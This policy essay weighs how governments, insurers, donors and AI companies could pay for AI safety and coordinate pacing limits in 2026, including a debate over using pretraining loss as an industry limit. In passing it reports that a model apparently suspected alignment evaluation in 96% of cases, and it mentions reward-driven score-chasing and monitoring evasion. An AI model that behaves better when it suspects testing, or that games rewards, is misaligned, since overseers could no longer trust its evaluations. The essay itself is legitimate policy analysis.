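Part of the American dispute is about discretion. US rules tell operators to keep radiation doses as low as is reasonably achievable, even when doses are already below the legal limit. Supporters say this requirement keeps operators looking for cheap improvements. Critics say the requirement has no clear stopping point, because whenever a company can afford another precaution, an official can call it reasonable.

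### American power over AI companies in 2026

Officials used far more discretion over AI companies in 2026. In June President Trump issued an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic did not restore until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

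Before the executive order, Narayanan and Kapoor ranked voluntary testing low on their scale of extraordinary measures because it could give defenders time to prepare. Forcing a company to withdraw a model ranks much higher. That measure fell on the developer rather than on anyone who had misused the model, and the executive branch imposed it without a new law. The events of June give some support to their fear of a slide from mild measures to severe ones. But the export powers that officials used against Anthropic predate the executive order, so the voluntary framework did not create them.

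An earlier dispute is more worrying because the government was not acting for safety reasons. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the military to sabotage or spying. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the designation as a worrying example of state control over AI.

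The leader of an AI-enabled coup would want to use AI in the ways that Anthropic ruled out. But an elected government can reasonably object to a private company setting limits on its army. Neither side's good intentions would settle the matter, because a later president or chief executive might use the same power differently. A law banning mass domestic surveillance by AI would bind both the government and the company.

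The events of 2026 suggest that a lack of AI legislation is not protection from the state, though accelerationists usually treat it that way. Congress had not set rules for releasing powerful models, and officials used powers they already had. A written rule could have specified which models it covered, what evidence officials needed, how long they could delay a release, and who would hear an appeal. Companies could have planned for it, and courts could have checked whether officials followed it.

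Discretion has advantages when the danger is new. Nobody can write a precise rule about an ability that no model has yet shown, and a company that knows the exact threshold can design a model to stay just below it. Legislators could let officials halt a release for a few weeks but require them to persuade a judge before extending the halt. Officials could withhold dangerous technical details and still publish the legal reasons.

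In early November 2026, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether officials are holding back the most dangerous models or the models of companies that have annoyed them.

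## Who can supply the safety that markets leave out?

Even with a law that lets officials halt a dangerous model, somebody has to pay to clean the air in schools, screen DNA orders and test how a new AI system behaves when it detects no monitoring. Governments and donors can fund this work directly, AI companies can do it at their own expense, and taxes or liability can make it profitable. These options slow AI capabilities by different amounts and give power to different people.

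| Option | Cost in capability | Who gains power | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on danger | Rises with the rate, up to an effective ban | Whoever sets the rate | Untried in AI |
| Liability and compulsory insurance | Small for products that rarely do harm | Courts and insurers | Some fixes for harm to users |
| Public institutes | Almost none | Few people, if the institute only tests and advises | Tests of models before release |
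| Philanthropy | Almost none | A few large donors | Grants for independent research |
| Pledges of AI labour | Depends on the share pledged | The companies | One large pledge, reportedly unkept |
| Agreements among companies | Depends on the limit | The companies that sign | Proposals |

### Taxing danger

Economists' usual remedy for harm to third parties is a Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou. The seller pays the expected cost of the harm to other people:

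tax = probability of the harm × damage to others

Suppose that running a model for a year adds a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that would cost other people $10 trillion. The tax is $10 million. If a safeguard costs $3 million and halves the chance of disaster, the company buys it, because its tax falls by $5 million. The company pays before anything goes wrong, so the tax works even for a disaster that would bankrupt it.

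The probability of disaster is hard to estimate. Somebody who puts it at one in 1,000 would set the tax at $10 billion, and there is no record of such disasters to show who is right. US administrations could not agree even on the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, which is about the same whoever emits it. Nielsen compares AI systems to guns, which also have many legitimate uses, but he points out that there is no reliable way to estimate how much harm an AI system could do. The physics of 1901 to 1932 looked beneficial, so a government in 1932 would have had no reason to tax it.

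The tax would also make responsible users pay for what bad actors do. Nielsen's partial answer is that today's customers help fund later, more dangerous systems and so bear some responsibility for them. For a system that could wipe out humanity, he thinks the right tax would be essentially unlimited, which amounts to a ban.

Nielsen suggests starting with narrow taxes, for example on security flaws or misinformation, and learning from those. People can at least count security flaws, but a company taxed on every known flaw has less reason to look for more, so outsiders would have to count them. A misinformation tax would give officials the power to decide what is false. To set the rates, he mentions a randomly chosen jury, or a body like the US Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates. Either might resist the companies' lobbyists better than a legislature would, but would be no better at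 estimating the probability of disaster.

### Liability and insurance

Courts avoid guessing at probabilities by waiting until somebody suffers harm and then measuring it. But a company can pay only what it owns. Compulsory insurance increases the amount it can pay and gives the insurer a reason to inspect it. The company in the earlier example, worth $200 billion, refused a $50 million safety measure because the measure was worth only $20 million to its owners. If the law made the company insure itself for a further $300 billion, the measure, which cuts the chance of catastrophe by one in 10,000, would also save the insurers $30 million in expected claims. If they passed all of that on in lower premiums, the company would break even on the measure.

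It would struggle to find an insurer willing to sell it the policy. The insurance broker Aon put the capital of the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, at roughly $700 billion in 2024, and that money also has to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. One faulty model could also lead thousands of customers to file claims at once. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including AIG, had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI risks from some policies.

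Nuclear power shows how much compulsory insurance can cover. Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each plant's operator buys about $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country pays into a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Operators therefore have a reason to care about one another's safety. But their liability is capped at that total, and the Japanese government has put the cost of the Fukushima accident at more than ¥20 trillion, roughly ten times as much. A similar scheme for AI would cover moderate accidents and leave the public to bear the worst ones.

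In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil suggests that when a company causes a small accident that could have been a catastrophe, the court should add punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked. Suppose a careless practice causes accidents that do $10 million of harm each, and one in 100,000 such accidents would instead become a $1 trillion catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe adds $10 million of expected harm to each small accident, so the court would double the damages.

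This makes the company pay earlier, while it can still afford to. But it depends on small accidents that resemble the large one happening first, and a recipe for ruin might not produce any. Judges would also have to estimate the same probabilities that make the tax unworkable. Neither insurance nor liability reduces capability much if a product is harmless. But compulsory insurance, like a licence, favours large companies over start-ups.

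### Public institutes

Governments can also fund safety work directly. The UK AI Security Institute grew out of a government taskforce that began in 2023 with £100 million. By its own account, the institute had about £66 million a year in 2025, plus access to public supercomputers. That July it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside research with an initial £15 million from several governments, companies and charities. The United States started smaller, with Congress allowing up to $10 million for a US institute in 2024.

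These sums are tiny beside the industry's. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). That is about 900 times the British institute's annual budget. One percent of GDP, usually the minimum for the United States in Jones's model, would be around £30 billion in Britain, more than 400 times the institute's budget. Britain also spends on protection outside the institute, but no plausible estimate of its other spending on AI protection would close that gap.

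The institute has provided information that customers would not have paid for. Its December 2026 report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* describes a test in which an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested than it would in actual use, so this finding weakens the evidence from all such tests, including Anthropic's own.

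Testing has almost no effect on capability and gives the testers little power, but it also gives them little influence over companies. The British government set up the institute without legal power to demand access to models, so the institute depends on companies' cooperation and cannot make them act on its findings. A public body could do more to protect the rest of society, because it needs nobody's permission to do so. Governments already run disease surveillance and can pay for air filters in schools.

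### Donors

Philanthropists can pay for work that neither customers nor voters have asked for. Open Philanthropy, a large US funder now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research in early 2025. Much larger sums may follow. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation said it would spend $25 billion on curing diseases and on "AI resilience", but it did not say how it would divide the money or set a deadline for spending it. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

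Most of this new money consists of shares in AI companies or depends on their value, so the donors have more to give if capability grows quickly and less if a government slows the industry down. A foundation whose wealth is in OpenAI shares would act against its own financial interest by funding a campaign to pause OpenAI's research, but not by funding vaccines. These donors are therefore better placed to supply protection outside AI systems than to judge whether development should continue. A handful of unelected donors would also decide which dangers receive attention.

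### A share of the machines' labour

The work that AI companies' own systems can do may soon be a more useful resource than money. A company's supply of this labour depends on how much text and code its computers can generate and how useful each piece is. The company can sell the labour, use it to build the next model, or use it for defence. One proposal is that companies pledge a fixed share to defence, including alignment research, the design of better institutions, and protection against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. They could write the share into their charters or let a separate safety body decide how to use it.

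Such a pledge might start from a figure that Anthropic has published. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that safety work took 6% of the computing the company used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. This work, which includes alignment, interpretability and evaluation, concerns the AI systems themselves. The figure does not show whether Anthropic spent anything on protecting the rest of society, and one week may not be typical.

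Giving safety research a larger share of computing might slow a company only modestly. If Anthropic raised that share from 6% to 20%, the rest of its research would have about 15% less computing. If computing triples each year and progress depends only on computing, the company would be about eight weeks behind where it would otherwise have been. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes the general point that each step in capability takes several times as much computing as the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its computing falls behind by less than one might expect.

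Companies would have strong reasons to relabel capability work as safety. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) say the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does as capability work. That would prevent cheating, but it would also make a pledge to defence impossible to fulfil. They therefore exclude some safety work and product development from the definition. They accept that they will sometimes count harmless work as capability research, which they think is better than counting capability research as harmless.

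In 2023 OpenAI made the one large pledge of computing power to AI safety so far, promising its team for aligning superintelligence 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received it. Such a pledge would be more credible if an outside auditor could measure the share and publish it every quarter.

### The companies' case for being at the frontier

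Amodei argues that a cautious company does more good by building leading models than by staying away. In his "race to the top" theory, Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible, and competition then spreads them. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes one of his examples. When somebody takes a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done this.

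This mechanism is real, and it works through the market for scarce researchers, which safety advocates often overlook. Companies at the frontier also find new dangers first and can test protections on the strongest systems. If advanced AI is coming anyway, the industry's practices may depend on who leads it.

thezvi replies that Anthropic is running two races at once. By racing to superintelligence it pushes rivals to hurry, and the practices it spreads on the way are in his view still "woefully inadequate". He adds that Amodei himself accepts that a company can set an example from second place. The recruiting evidence also comes from Amodei, and thezvi suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

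### Whom companies hire

Recruits' influence is also limited because they can press a company only for things they care about, and in Nielsen's hiring model, companies hire people whose concerns already fit the business. This selection doesn't require anyone to be insincere.

The effect grows over time, because students notice which topics lead to well-paid jobs. Nielsen concludes that a safety researcher whom an AI company would hire is probably working on market safety, and that this work may even harm non-market safety. He also thinks companies tend to lose their good intentions as they grow. In the late 1990s, an acquaintance of his who said he was against smoking worked for a small mail-order cigarette company in Santa Fe. When customers quit smoking, the company sent them a congratulatory hamper of treats. A much larger tobacco firm later bought the company, and Nielsen suspects the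 hampers stopped soon afterward.

The model explains why companies' hiring is a poor guide to which safety work matters most. It does not show that the people they hire do no good, or that the researchers they pass over are worse off. When a company starts paying a researcher's salary, donors who used to support that researcher can fund someone else. The model also does not easily explain decisions such as Anthropic's strict filter on biological questions, which selection makes rarer but does not rule out.

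### Nielsen's test

Nielsen judges a company by whether it is now making major sacrifices for non-market safety. He stresses the present because companies have broken promises about the future. OpenAI originally said it would be open and not-for-profit, with a board that put humanity above profit. Anthropic said it would concentrate on research rather than products that drive the market. In 2024 Nielsen wrote that neither had kept these commitments. OpenAI can reply that its nonprofit foundation still formally controls the company.

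Anthropic's record in 2026 offers evidence for both sides. In February it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. In November it delayed the first stage of training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, without waiting for anyone else. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from capability work to safety, monitoring and compliance, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. OpenAI's pause in September had a similar purpose.

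Anthropic stopped promising this step in February, then took it in November. The step slows capability development whether or not it was promised, but a promise is more useful to others because rivals, regulators and anyone building protections can plan around it.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that the delay cost Anthropic much. Nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day training begins, and Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough. It kept selling new models throughout. Its shares rose about 7% on the day the delay made headlines, though index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons. The post accepts that some delay probably happened, since Anthropic also disclosed one in its prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal trouble.

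Nielsen asks for sacrifices on the safety that a purely selfish company would leave out. Even a costly delay meets only half of that test. Anthropic used the time partly to improve alignment and to make its models harder to steal. Better protection against theft helps the public, because thieves could use a stolen model without its safeguards. But it also protects the company's most valuable property, so a purely selfish company would pay for much of it.

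### Outsiders inside the companies

If companies judge their own safety too leniently, they can let outsiders assess it. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. It cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions, which it said would be narrow. A month later OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

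METR's first results show how much redaction matters. METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, where, according to Infobae, Claude already led 26% of AI research and development and took some part in more than 90%. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely states its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster.

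That reason is reasonable, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would help rivals do the same. But readers still have to trust METR, and this matters more because METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have interpreted it differently. METR could at least say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing.

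The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power and independence. Examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its conduct, and the bank cannot refuse them access. METR can only write a report, and it has access because Anthropic allows it. A government could reduce this weakness by requiring companies to admit embedded assessors and letting a few officials read the full reports. Amodei has asked for a law that would require such assessors.

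Embedded assessors help other people judge whether a company's safety is sufficient, which Nielsen's condition requires somebody to do. They have almost no effect on AI capabilities, but they provide no protection themselves.

### Walking out

Others want safety-minded people to stop helping frontier AI companies. On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organisers also cited the February decision. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

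The signatures show that Anthropic's reputation for caution no longer convinces many informed people. They are weaker evidence of what Anthropic should do instead, because the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who are unlikely to agree on a remedy.

Bengio's call has more direct effects. If Amodei is right that companies copy practices to attract recruits, they should respond when recruits refuse to join. Nielsen's model suggests that society would lose little non-market safety if safety researchers left, because most of them were not producing it. But companies would lose some of the people most likely to object to a reckless decision, notice a concealed fault or help an embedded assessor find the right documents. A mass departure would probably do the most good if those who left could continue their work elsewhere, which would again depend on public and charitable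 funding.

### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

A company that holds back alone falls behind its rivals, so the obvious remedy is for all of them to hold back together. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until people's ability to monitor AI had reached "a certain concrete milestone", according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. He thinks that AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, and that its capabilities may then grow faster than people's ability to monitor it.

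Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, extended this to superintelligence on 30 November. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the limits they proposed could move as safeguards improve and human abilities grow. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* explains that acting jointly is meant to protect careful companies from a competitive disadvantage.

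This is close to Nielsen's sufficiency condition but covers much less. The first limit would depend on whether developers can monitor their models, so a company could pass it without any improvement in the world's defences against engineered diseases.

OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. If it typically gives the correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is about eight, and a lower figure is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss:

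loss = − average of ln(probability given to the correct token)

Loss is an attractive measure because it keeps falling smoothly as models improve, whereas models soon reach top marks on many ordinary tests. Publishing the figures put OpenAI at some disadvantage, since rivals can now see where it stands.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He publishes Anthropic's own figures and offers to work on shared measures, but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to write code and solve problems. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his comparison of loss with an index of what finished models can do.

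| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit that required loss to stay above 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit at GPT-4's level would therefore have permitted nearly everything OpenAI achieved in that time.

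The second drawback is that developers could game the measure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note that somebody could surely build an extremely capable model without using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text worse than it otherwise could, so it would look less advanced than it was.

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which is riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds, citing Anthropic's post, that companies could spend the waiting time finding better training methods.

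Pachocki had acknowledged some of these problems and proposed using perplexity alongside other measurements. Larsen and colleagues still think limiting perplexity would be good, though weaker than other ways of slowing down. Kaplan would combine tests of finished models with direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, records of how much AI speeds up research, and embedded auditors. He would also have companies wait before using a new model to build its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days.

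Kaplan's mixture would be harder to game than one number, but companies would have more trouble agreeing on it because they would have to decide how much each part counted. Both proposals need somebody to check the figures. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, that outsiders cannot verify them, and that the company does not say how anyone would enforce the limits.

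### The antitrust obstacle

Even with a perfect measure, the companies might end up in court. US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they supply, because such agreements usually raise prices or deprive customers of better products. A promise by the leading AI companies not to build anything above a certain capability looks much like such an agreement.

Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In 1978 a professional society that had forbidden its engineers to compete on price for contracts argued before the Supreme Court that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings and bridges. The Court rejected the argument because antitrust law assumes that competition serves the public and leaves exceptions to Congress. AI companies can say that they would restrict danger, not price competition, but a judge might find that they would restrict both.

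Companies already face this risk. The Associated Press reported that on 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put the question to antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

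Their caution is reasonable, because an exemption for safety agreements would let the largest companies meet to decide how fast their industry moves and on what terms newcomers may join. Without an exemption, each company can still set its own limit, and Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan as one that companies could adopt individually. Companies can generally share methods for testing models too, provided that they don't use the meetings to divide up the market. But individual limits last only as long as each company trusts its rivals to keep theirs, and the companies need to talk to build that trust.

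A law would remove most of the difficulty, because companies that obey a legal requirement are not making an agreement with one another. It would also bind companies that never volunteered. Amodei wrote in November that legislation was the only way to ensure wide compliance, even though his own theory is that good practices spread through competition.

American law would not bind Chinese companies. ChinaTalk estimates that they are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, their rivals would have less to copy, so the lead would shrink by less than the delay. The estimate is uncertain, but it suggests that the United States could put some limits on its own companies before China agreed to any, and still keep its lead.
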